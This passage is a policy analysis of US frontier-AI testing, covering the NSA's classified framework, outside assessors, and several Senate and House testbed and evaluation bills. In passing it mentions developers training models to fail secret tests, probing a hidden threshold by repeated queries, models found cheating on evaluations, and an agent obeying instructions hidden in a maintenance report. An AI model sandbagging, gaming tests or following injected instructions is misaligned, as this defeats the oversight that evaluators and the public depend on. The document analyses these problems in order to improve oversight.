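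The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House didn't release the framework either, although it is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew roughly what the rules would be, while smaller developers, most security researchers and the public did not. The White House also didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

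On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) gave the Commerce Department 20 working days to respond. On September 1 the group sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

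The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter. The framework seems to have remained unpublished into December.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The public doesn't know which models, if any, the agency has designated as covered. GPT-6.2 Astra would be an obvious candidate because it broke into UK AISI's hardest network in every attempt, though that evidence comes from British testing.

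President Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force," on October 4 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). It has no known role in the classified tests. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, with the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI, Reuters reported. This appointment may matter more to the tests because Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

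### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Foreign developers could use the tasks as training material for hacking. Some of the best tasks might also involve real flaws that software makers haven't fixed, or methods that American intelligence agencies use, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

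Hiding the threshold is harder to justify and to carry out. A secret threshold stops a developer from aiming just below it, but under Section 3(b) a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and each answer helps reveal where the threshold is. Suppose Heron's developer has saved 16 versions of the model in order of ability and knows that the weakest is below the threshold and the strongest is above it. It asks about a version near the middle, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Four questions are enough to find the first version above the threshold. The government could limit the number of questions, but then honest developers would get less warning.

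Publishing scores carries some risk too, because a criminal could use them to choose the best model for an attack. The risk seems small for models on public sale, since developers already advertise their results on hacking benchmarks. Published scores can be useful, as the British response to Zero Energy showed. Thousands of American hospitals and utilities can't use classified scores as a warning, because their staff have no security clearance.

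The government has very little reason to keep the framework's procedures secret. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need protection, and that is true of the test questions. But the government could publish how long it keeps a model, what it may use the model for, how it chooses trusted partners, and how a developer can challenge a result without helping anyone cheat on the test. Publishing these rules would let outsiders check whether the government is following them.

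### The NSA's several roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely even if everyone is honest, as the setup errors in the o1 evaluation showed. Scores near a threshold also depend on luck. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks with a threshold of 50, a model that would solve 45% in the long run has nearly a one in five chance of reaching the threshold, and a model that would solve 55% has about a 13% chance of falling short. A developer that can't see the questions, the transcripts or the threshold can't show that this happened to its model.

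The NSA's other work makes the problem worse, because the agency breaks into foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones. A model with exceptional hacking ability is therefore both a danger for it to assess and a tool it might want. Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals," according to the Congressional Research Service. Designation leads to early access, so an agency that wants access to all models has a reason to set the threshold low.

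It could also be tempted to keep quiet about a flaw that a model finds during testing, because an unpatched flaw is useful for spying. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model that a developer lends it, which could partly address this problem. The framework has not been released, so it is not publicly known whether it contains such limits.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and tried to keep it out of government business after the company refused to let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose. There is no evidence that the dispute has affected the NSA's testing, but Anthropic is being asked to give the agency its strongest models without being able to see how the agency will judge them.

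One argument for the arrangement is that few organizations could replace the NSA, which already has cleared specialists and secure computers. The order also requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, the director of CISA and others. They could object to an unreasonable threshold, but consultation gives them no veto, and they all answer to the same president. CISA in particular may not be a strong check. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

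### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors, while cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. These centers are nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The federation's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorize them.

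These centers have advantages over a commercial testing company. Their staff can work with classified material, the centers already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they avoid the conflict of interest that Scale AI has when it tests its customers' models.

But the objection was about independence from the NSA, and the proposal does more to secure independence from the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The Federation counts the centers' "existing working relationships" with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as a strength, but a center that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to report that the NSA director has set a bad threshold.

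It would be better if an official outside the Defense Department chose the assessors and drew some of them from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Most of these laboratories are also federally funded research centers, and ten already belong to the Center's testing taskforce. The assessors should also send a classified copy of their report to the congressional intelligence committees, so that the NSA director could still overrule the assessors but couldn't hide the disagreement.

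The Federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts and equipment. That may be too optimistic, because the government has at most 30 days with a model. If the assessor needed ten days to repeat the tests, the NSA would have to finish its own in 20.

Most of the checking could happen when no model is awaiting assessment. Assessors could examine the questions, the scoring software and the threshold once or twice a year, then read only a sample of transcripts for each new model. If the software marked 10 of 100 tasks wrongly, a random sample of 20 would include at least one error about 90% of the time. Finding one error would be enough reason to read the remaining transcripts. This would take a few days and would catch the kind of mistake that the Center and UK AISI found in their own work.

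Better assessment would have done little to change the decisions of June 2026, however, because officials banned Fable because of a company's report. They ignored the test evidence they had, and would have ignored a second team's findings too. To change that, the government would have to commit to explaining in writing, at least to the developer and Congress, how its restrictions follow from test results.

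The Federation's other recommendation, which is easier to adopt, is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can find and fix flaws in its own systems first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with cybersecurity, but these are the organizations least likely to have contacts in the White House. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests and would give a small utility that the government had passed over some basis for asking why.

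## The proposed national-laboratory testbed program

The Energy Department's national laboratories already lend specialists and equipment to the Center, but a small company with an AI product has no obvious way to ask them for a test. Section 102 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) (S. 3952) would set up a shared testing program open to companies of all sizes. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced the bill on February 26, 2026. The announcement, Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), presented the testbeds mainly as a way to speed up innovation to support economic growth and national security.

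### What Section 102 would set up

The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also the Director of NIST, and the Secretary of Energy would have a year from enactment to establish the program together. The section has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. They would coordinate with the head of the National Science Foundation, whom the section calls "the Director." The national laboratories, other federal laboratories, universities and companies could take part.

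The two departments would have to:

- develop automated and repeatable tests of AI systems, as far as practicable;
- where practicable, design tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing, and look for ways to reduce the amount;
- give priority to finding security vulnerabilities, including those related to autonomous hacking, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, using classified testbeds at the laboratories if necessary;
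- organize a hackathon to look for security flaws in AI systems;
- let makers of foundation models (general models that others adapt to many tasks), and of agents and robots built on them, test their models voluntarily.

The three levels of computing matter because agent tests are expensive. If a low-level test cost $2,000, a medium-level one $40,000 and a high-level one $600,000, giving 100 products the high-level test would cost $60 million. Giving all 100 the low-level test, the worst ten the medium-level test and the worst two the high-level test would cost $1.8 million.

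With this approach, a cheap test can pass a product that a better test would fail. GAO's prewritten prompts, for example, did not work on any of the four platforms that later gave its investigators attack plans. A careful program would therefore also run the expensive test on a few randomly chosen products that passed the cheap one.

The hackathon clause doesn't specify who could enter, which systems they would attack or whether anyone would publish the results, and a single weekend event would satisfy it.

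### Confidentiality, payment and expiry

Companies would decide which of the material they provided was confidential. The bill would exempt that material from freedom of information requests, and access to it "shall be limited to the contributing private sector person and the Institute," meaning NIST. Read literally, this would exclude the laboratory staff who would run many of the tests, since they don't work for NIST. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, because the same section makes the Energy Department an equal partner.

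The bill would allow officials to publish aggregated results that don't identify the companies, but wouldn't require it. It is less clear about whether they could publish individual companies' scores. The tester produces these scores, so they may not count as content that the company "provided," and officials might be free to publish them. But the clause on aggregated results suggests that the sponsors expected officials to publish only those. A company would want this settled before deciding whether to volunteer.

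Section 104 would require anyone who receives Energy Department resources under the program to pay for them under a written agreement. "The Secretary", which is not defined in the section, could waive payment where this served the Commerce Department's missions. Another clause would bar Commerce from using the Energy Department's money. A waiver would still leave the Energy Department paying for staff and electricity, which would give it good reason to object. Neither Section 102 nor Section 104 authorizes any money for the tests.

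Section 104 also requires the Commerce Secretary to prevent duplication of work by the laboratories and "relevant industries." That is sensible for buying computers, but independent testing often means deliberately repeating a developer's own test. A developer could cite this clause to argue against such repeat testing by the government.

The program would end seven years after enactment. If the bill became law in July 2027, the program would have to start by July 2028 and would expire in July 2034. The departments would have to evaluate it within three years of its start and report to Congress, so the evaluation could come as late as July 2031, three years before the program expired. A progress report on agreements, schedules and costs would be due within a year of enactment, but it might have little to describe because the program's start has the same deadline.

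The three-year review would be required to measure how well the program encouraged partnerships and the use of AI, but not whether its tests were accurate or found serious flaws. A program that signed up many companies could therefore get an excellent review even if it missed every important vulnerability. Three years is also a long time in this field, since models would go through more than seven doublings at the 4.7-month doubling time that UK AISI estimated for hacking tasks.

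### How the proposal changed

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the text that Cantwell introduced in April 2024 and the substitute that the Commerce Committee reported that December. The April version was more demanding. It directed the proposed AI Safety Institute to work with the Energy Department and others to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations," including red-teaming as its director considered appropriate. It also listed tasks for the voluntary foundation-model program, including regular testing of accuracy and bias, public evaluations, and public reports if officials thought them appropriate.

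The committee removed all of this, leaving the office only to support red-teaming and share good practice. It also shortened the definition of red-teaming to structured adversarial testing, dropping the examples of what testers should look for, such as harmful outputs. The 2026 bill keeps these changes and adds the hackathon. Officials would still have to develop repeatable tests, but they would not have to repeat any of them by a deadline or on a schedule.

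The Trump administration can't have been directly responsible for dropping regular benchmarking, because the committee reported its version a month before the president took office. The change also mattered less than it appears to, because the April text didn't define "regular," so one round of tests a year might have been enough, and companies could still have declined to take part in the voluntary program. But the wording would have given Congress a simple question to ask at a hearing, namely which tests the office had run that year.

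A separate proposal, the TEST AI Act, concerns AI that federal agencies use. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced it in 2024 after months of talks with NIST, the Energy Department and laboratories including Sandia and Los Alamos, according to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*. The advocacy group Encode described the version a committee approved that year as a seven-year pilot at the national laboratories. It included testbeds for red-teaming and blue-teaming, which means practicing a system's defense.

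The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) mentions neither kind of teaming. NIST would run the pilot in coordination with the Energy Department, and the two departments would sign a memorandum on access to the laboratories. A working group of up to ten people from government, companies and universities would then write a public strategy for measuring qualities such as reliability, security and privacy. The departments would have 180 days to sign the memorandum and another 90 to set up the group, which would then have a year to write its strategy. If each step took the full time, NIST would have about three months left to build testbeds before its two-year deadline.

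The working group is still a good idea because it would force officials to state publicly, before building anything, what they intend to measure. S. 3952 requires no such strategy, and officials would consult outsiders only as they consider appropriate.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, copies most of the Senate's testbed program. It would correct two of the drafting problems by letting "the personnel of the Program" see confidential material and by making clear that the Commerce Secretary can waive payment.

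| Version | In charge | Deadline | Regular testing required | Hackathon | Access to confidential material | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, April 2024 | NIST, with Energy | 180 days | yes | no | no specific rule | none |
| Senate committee, December 2024 | NIST and Energy | 1 year | no | no | company and NIST | 7 years |
| TEST AI Act, 2025 | NIST, with Energy | 2 years | no | no | no specific rule | none |
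| S. 3952, 2026 | NIST and Energy | 1 year | no | yes | company and NIST | 7 years |
| House draft, 2026 | Energy and NIST | 1 year | no | yes | company and program staff | 7 years |

The House draft would add mandatory rules alongside this voluntary program. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also authorize $300 million for the Center over three years, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, but it sets aside nothing specifically for the testbeds.

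The controversy over the House draft has mostly concerned other provisions, especially a three-year ban on state laws that target the development of AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* quoted a group of House Democrats who said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue." The sponsors had asked for comments before formally introducing the draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The testbed program's fate may therefore depend on how the dispute over those other provisions is resolved.

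None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August, when the legislation-tracking website Modern Action listed its latest action as a star print (a corrected reprint). There is no sign of a committee vote since. The TEST AI Act also stalled after going to the Commerce Committee, according to LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025*. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on January 3, 2027.

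Cantwell has since moved toward stronger rules. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described an outline Cantwell published in October, which calls for NIST to set safety standards for frontier models and for the government and outside groups to test them continuously. An aide said that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. The outline isn't a bill, and Cantwell isn't involved in separate legislation that Senate Majority Leader John Thune is preparing. But Democrats will control the Senate from January, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee that has been holding S. 3952.

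### A laboratory test that already happened

The national laboratories worked with Anthropic on nuclear risk without needing a new law. In April 2024 the company began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the partnership worked.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

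The partners couldn't test the classifier on real material because they had to protect the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

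In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the makeup of the test. If a share h of the prompts was worrying, the errors were 5.2% of h, so

0.052 × h = 0.038, and h ≈ 0.73.

About 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were therefore harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 tries, the true rate could be almost 4%. That matters because most real conversations about nuclear weapons are innocent. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are worrying. A classifier that catches 95% of the worrying ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

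Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, in which the NNSA's guidance had shaped both the classifier and the prompts.

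Anthropic's account gives no results from the year of red-teaming, so the public learned how well the filter worked but not how much relevant information the models contained. Still, the list of indicators is a good precedent for Section 102 because it let weapons specialists share something useful with a company without revealing the underlying secrets.

The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the company's technology. An official under orders to cut ties might not distinguish between testing a model for danger and using it for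 office work.

### One test, from request to public result

Imagine that Section 102 is law and a company with 30 employees sells Sluice, an agent that adjusts pumps for water utilities. Sluice runs on Heron, the imaginary model from the first section. The company wants to know whether an attacker could hide instructions in a maintenance report and make Sluice shut off the water.

The company applies to the voluntary program. It qualifies because Section 102 covers agents built on foundation models, but the bill has no rules about who goes first. Officials might reasonably prefer to spend their time on a new frontier model that millions of people will use, so Sluice could wait a year.

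Once officials accept Sluice, it labels its software and its customers' network plans as confidential. The best test site is a national laboratory with a copy of a water plant's control room, but under the Senate's wording the laboratory's staff can't see the files. NIST could send its own employees to run the test, or Sluice could leave the files unlabeled and lose the bill's protection against freedom of information requests. The House wording would avoid the problem.

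The low-level test sends Sluice 500 stored attacks, and a few of them work. The medium-level test confirms the weakness on a simulated plant. The high-level test would use real pumps and attacks tailored to Sluice, and we assume it would cost $600,000. That is 4% of the roughly $15 million the Center had for all its work in 2026, and a company with 30 employees probably couldn't pay it either. Without a waiver or money from Congress, testing could stop after the medium level.

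If someone paid for the test, the laboratory would want to use a classified testbed, because the most realistic attacks come from intelligence reports. But Sluice normally connects to Heron over the internet, and classified computers don't have an ordinary internet connection. Heron's developer would have to install a copy of the model at the laboratory, which it might refuse to do for a small customer. The laboratory could use unclassified attacks instead, but the test would be less realistic.

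If the developer agrees, the laboratory runs 50 attacks and Sluice obeys 12 of them, or 24%. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 36%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. The company's engineers have no security clearances, so the laboratory can't show them the attacks, but it can write an unclassified description of the warning signs, as the NNSA did. The engineers use the description to add a rule requiring a person to approve any command to stop a pump, and the laboratory repeats the test.

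Officials then have to decide what to tell the public. If 20 companies have tested similar agents, they could publish that the typical agent obeyed 18% of the attacks, without naming any company. If only two companies have taken part, Sluice's maker could use its own score and a published average of 18% to work out that its competitor scored 12%. Officials would then have to wait for more participants or publish less.

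Even a good average is of limited use to a water utility, which needs to know about the agent it plans to buy. The utility can ask Sluice's maker for the score, and Section 102 doesn't stop the company from sharing it. But companies with bad scores will be less willing to share theirs. The pooled average is more useful to people writing security standards, who need to know how common a weakness is.

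### Whether existing facilities are enough

One could argue that the program needs no new law because most of it already exists. Ten national laboratories belong to the Center's taskforce, and the NNSA tested Claude under an ordinary partnership. Encode lists other federal resources, including an AI testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, computing platforms funded by the National Science Foundation, and tools from the Pentagon's research agency for defending models against attack. Under S. 3952, officials must use existing solutions as far as possible and may carry out the new program through an existing one.

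This argument is right about equipment and technical skill. Section 102 would not give the national laboratories any scientific ability they lack now. The TEST AI Act's sponsors also started from what the laboratories already have. Luján said that government testbeds would "help leverage the talent of our National Laboratories" (Office of Sen. Jim Risch, 2025).

Section 102 is weaker on who can use the facilities. It mentions "companies of all sizes" twice but reserves no places for small ones. Sluice's maker lacks the staff and standing that let Anthropic spend more than a year working with a nuclear weapons agency. An agency could admit small companies without a new law, but it would have little reason to while the largest developers were offering it their newest models. A law could require it to reserve some places for small companies.

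A law would also make confidentiality more certain. Freedom of information law already protects many trade secrets, but an agency or a court may have to decide whether a particular document qualifies. Under Section 102, the company's own label would be enough. Companies might therefore volunteer more information, though they could also label embarrassing material that contained no trade secrets.

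The February order against Anthropic is a good reason to want a statute, because a president can end an informal partnership in a day but can't repeal a law. S. 3952 would only partly solve this problem. Officials would have to keep the program running, but no particular company would have a right to a test, so they could keep delaying tests for a company the White House disliked.

Funding is the larger gap. Congress could pay for more laboratory tests through the existing budgets of NIST and the Energy Department without passing Section 102. If it passed Section 102 without adding money, the departments could meet most of their duties under it with a few cheap automated tests and one hackathon.

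## How much the law should leave to the director

Section 101 of S. 3952 would write the Center into law for the first time, and several other bills would do the same or go further. The bills differ mainly in how much they leave to an official's judgment. A testing office has five decisions to make: which AI systems are covered, whether to test them, which tests to run, whom to consult, and what to publish. Congress can treat each decision differently. For example, it could require a test of every major new model but let specialists choose all the questions.

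### Four bills compared

Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on April 27. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went before the House Science Committee in the last week of June. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the June 22 text. Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. S. 2938 would put a testing program in the Energy Department and, unlike the other three, require developers to take part.

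| | S. 3952, Section 101 | H.R. 8516 | H.R. 9363 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of NIST | Director of NIST | director of the Center | Energy Secretary |
| Which systems count | any AI system | any, except common products with AI built in | "covered" systems, which the director defines | "advanced" systems, which the bill defines |
| Whether to test | a duty to "assess" systems, with no schedule | "may" | a duty, with no schedule | a duty to offer tests; developers must take part |
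| Which tests | director | director | director, within a list of risks | Secretary, but including expert red-teaming |
| Whom to consult | a consortium, every quarter | five agencies and a consortium | named departments and intelligence agencies | nobody named |
| What to publish | aggregated results, optional | no specific rule | evaluations, optional | no duty to publish |
| Money | none | $10 million, for 2027 only | $20 million a year | none |
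| Expiry | none | 6 years | 5 years | 7 years |

A definition in a statute is easy to apply but goes out of date. The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, covered any foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer can count its operations and know whether the law applies. But suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model with hacking skills that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that took only 5 × 10²⁵, which the law would not cover.

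H.R. 9363 would give the Center's director 180 days to publish a definition of the models the Center is supposed to test, based on "characteristics and capabilities" that matter to national or economic security. The director would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of CISA. The director could update the definition to keep up with the technology, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the definition covers it.

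H.R. 8516 excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, so it might not cover some of the office software that volunteers attacked at CAMLIS in 2024.

The bills' verbs matter most for whether the director must test at all. In H.R. 8516, the Center's activities "may include" evaluations and benchmarking. Under S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill, the Center "shall" carry out 17 functions, including guidelines for watermarking and a list of occupations that need AI training. A director could still assign one person to assess AI systems and everyone else to the other 16 functions. H.R. 9363 makes evaluation a central duty and requires the Center to cover both American and adversary systems, but sets no minimum number of tests.

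H.R. 9363 makes a sensible compromise on the choice of tests. It names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as risks for the voluntary evaluations, and lists seven security problems for the Center to work on, including jailbreaks and attacks that hide harmful code in a saved model file. Both lists start with a form of "including," so the director can add to them.

The consultation clauses restrict the director less than they seem to. Under S. 3952, the director must consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups every quarter, but could ignore all of its advice. H.R. 9363 requires the director to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but lets the director decide which outsiders to consult, if any.

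H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 make publication optional. H.R. 8516 has no rule on publishing evaluations, but it ties the Center to a section of a 2007 law on the open exchange of federal research results. Staff and the public could report violations anonymously. If officials ordered the Center to suppress a finding, a scientist there would at least have a formal way to complain, which might be more useful than an optional publication clause.

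None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill that a House committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three newer proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations.

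| | Who tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent verification organizations | a Commerce regulator could block a model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organizations | developers would need government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | the Commerce Secretary could block a model |

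Obernolte introduced the first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised that the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4.

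Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to another release from Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes how officials treated GPT-5.6, though the White House insists that companies need no permission.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on November 19 and had released a discussion draft by December 4. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after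 18 months.

These bills also give officials discretion, but over a more important decision, whether a model can go on the market. A director who misjudges a model under H.R. 9363 writes a bad report, while a Commerce Secretary who misjudges one under the SAFE AI Act can keep a product off the market or let a dangerous one through. The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards would at least let a developer check the decision against them. The FRONTIER Act has no such standards, so its regulator might have more freedom to block a model than the bill's reputation as the mildest of the three suggests.

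### A model one month from release

In this example, Heron's developer plans to launch it on June 1, and the developer's own tests in late April show that Heron is very good at breaking into networks. Each text is treated in turn as the law, with all its provisions in effect.

Under S. 3952, the developer decides whether the Center sees Heron before launch. If it agrees, the Center chooses the tests, but only the developer and the Center can see material that the developer marks as confidential. This restriction might keep specialists from NSA and CISA, who helped judge o1's hacking results in 2024, from seeing much of the evidence on Heron. Congress would get an annual report on what the consortium's members had contributed, but the report need not mention Heron. The public might see Heron's score as part of an average.

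Under H.R. 8516, either the developer or the Director of NIST could decline testing, and the director would choose the tests. Congress would receive the Center's budget, goals and measures of success, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell Congress about Heron.

Under H.R. 9363, Heron would probably be a covered system, but the developer could still refuse testing before launch. The Center would then have to wait until June 1 and test the public version with its safeguards on. If the developer agreed, the director would choose the hacking tests and could send the results directly to the National Security Council before the launch. The director would also have the right to join any White House process on AI policy. That would be a change, since nobody from the Center was on the list of officials in the first White House discussions of Anthropic's Mythos.

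Congress would wait longer, because the Commerce Secretary reports only once a year on new capabilities that could affect national security. The report is due within 90 days of the president's budget. If the budget came out in early February, the report would be due in early May, so Heron's June launch could go unmentioned for 11 months. The director could publish the evaluation sooner, but would need the developer's consent to include any information the developer had supplied.

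Under S. 2938, the developer would have to take part in testing and, on request, hand over Heron's code, training data and parameters. Deploying Heron without complying would cost the developer at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would choose the tests. The developer would get a formal report and Congress would get a yearly plan that summarizes test outcomes, but the bill doesn't guarantee the public access to either.

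S. 2938 is less strict than its penalties suggest. It sets no passing score, so a developer that participates and supplies what the Secretary requests can launch Heron even after a terrible result. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so a slow or hostile department could delay Heron for months if "participate" means completing them. If it only means signing up and answering requests, Heron could launch untested when the department requests nothing.

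Under both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, an independent verification organization would test Heron and a regulator would decide what to do about the findings. If the regulator does nothing, Heron stays off the market under the MONITOR Act until someone approves it, whereas it seems that Heron could launch under the FRONTIER Act unless someone blocks it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested Heron before its developer's own staff used it, so officials would already have known about its hacking capabilities a month before launch. But if the law had been less than 18 months old, they might have been able to use only the emergency power.

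H.R. 8516 and H.R. 9363 would also bar every level of government from regulating a company on the basis of information it gives the Center. This protects the candor that voluntary testing depends on, but officials who wanted to stop Heron might have to rely on evidence from other sources. They could still block it because of another company's report, as they did with Anthropic's models.

It's also unclear whether a test result counts as information from the company, since the company supplies the model but the Center produces the score. Congress should settle this, because whether these bills would create an early warning system for regulators or only a research program depends on the answer.

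### Arguments for discretion

Tests go out of date faster than Congress can amend a law. A law passed in January 2026 might reasonably have required a hacking test on The Last Ones, UK AISI's first simulated company network. By December, that test would have been almost useless for assessing the best models.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a July press release on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." He wants competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom promotes that system, but he's right that freezing the rules won't work.

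Evaluators also discover new problems as they work. The Center found models cheating on its tests only after it built a tool to search its records. A director with a fixed list of tests and a small staff might have postponed building it, and the Center would have kept publishing less reliable scores.

Secrecy is another reason to give the director discretion, since a statute that described the weapons questions would reveal them. A rigid duty to publish would also be hard to combine with voluntary access, because a developer that knew the Center had to publish every bad result could stop sharing unreleased models.

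These are good arguments, but they apply to different decisions. The speed of the technology is a good reason to let specialists choose the tests and update the definition of a covered system, but a poor one to let them skip testing. The need for secrecy justifies withholding test questions and some results from the public, but cleared members of Congress can read a classified report. None of these arguments supports letting a director run no tests for a year without telling anyone.

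### Arguments for fixed duties

A legal duty gives Congress something to measure, such as how many developers' strongest models the Center failed to test that year. If the law says only "may include," the Center could test none of them and the director could still truthfully say that it had complied.

More than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory testing in a letter of September 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They also wanted mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government.

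Two of the groups that signed the September letter, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, had praised S. 3952 in February, in statements collected in Office of Sen. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). A group can support a modest bill and still want a stronger one, and the Alliance had already asked for follow-up legislation. But the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, which the letter cites, seem to have persuaded both groups that codifying a voluntary office wasn't enough.

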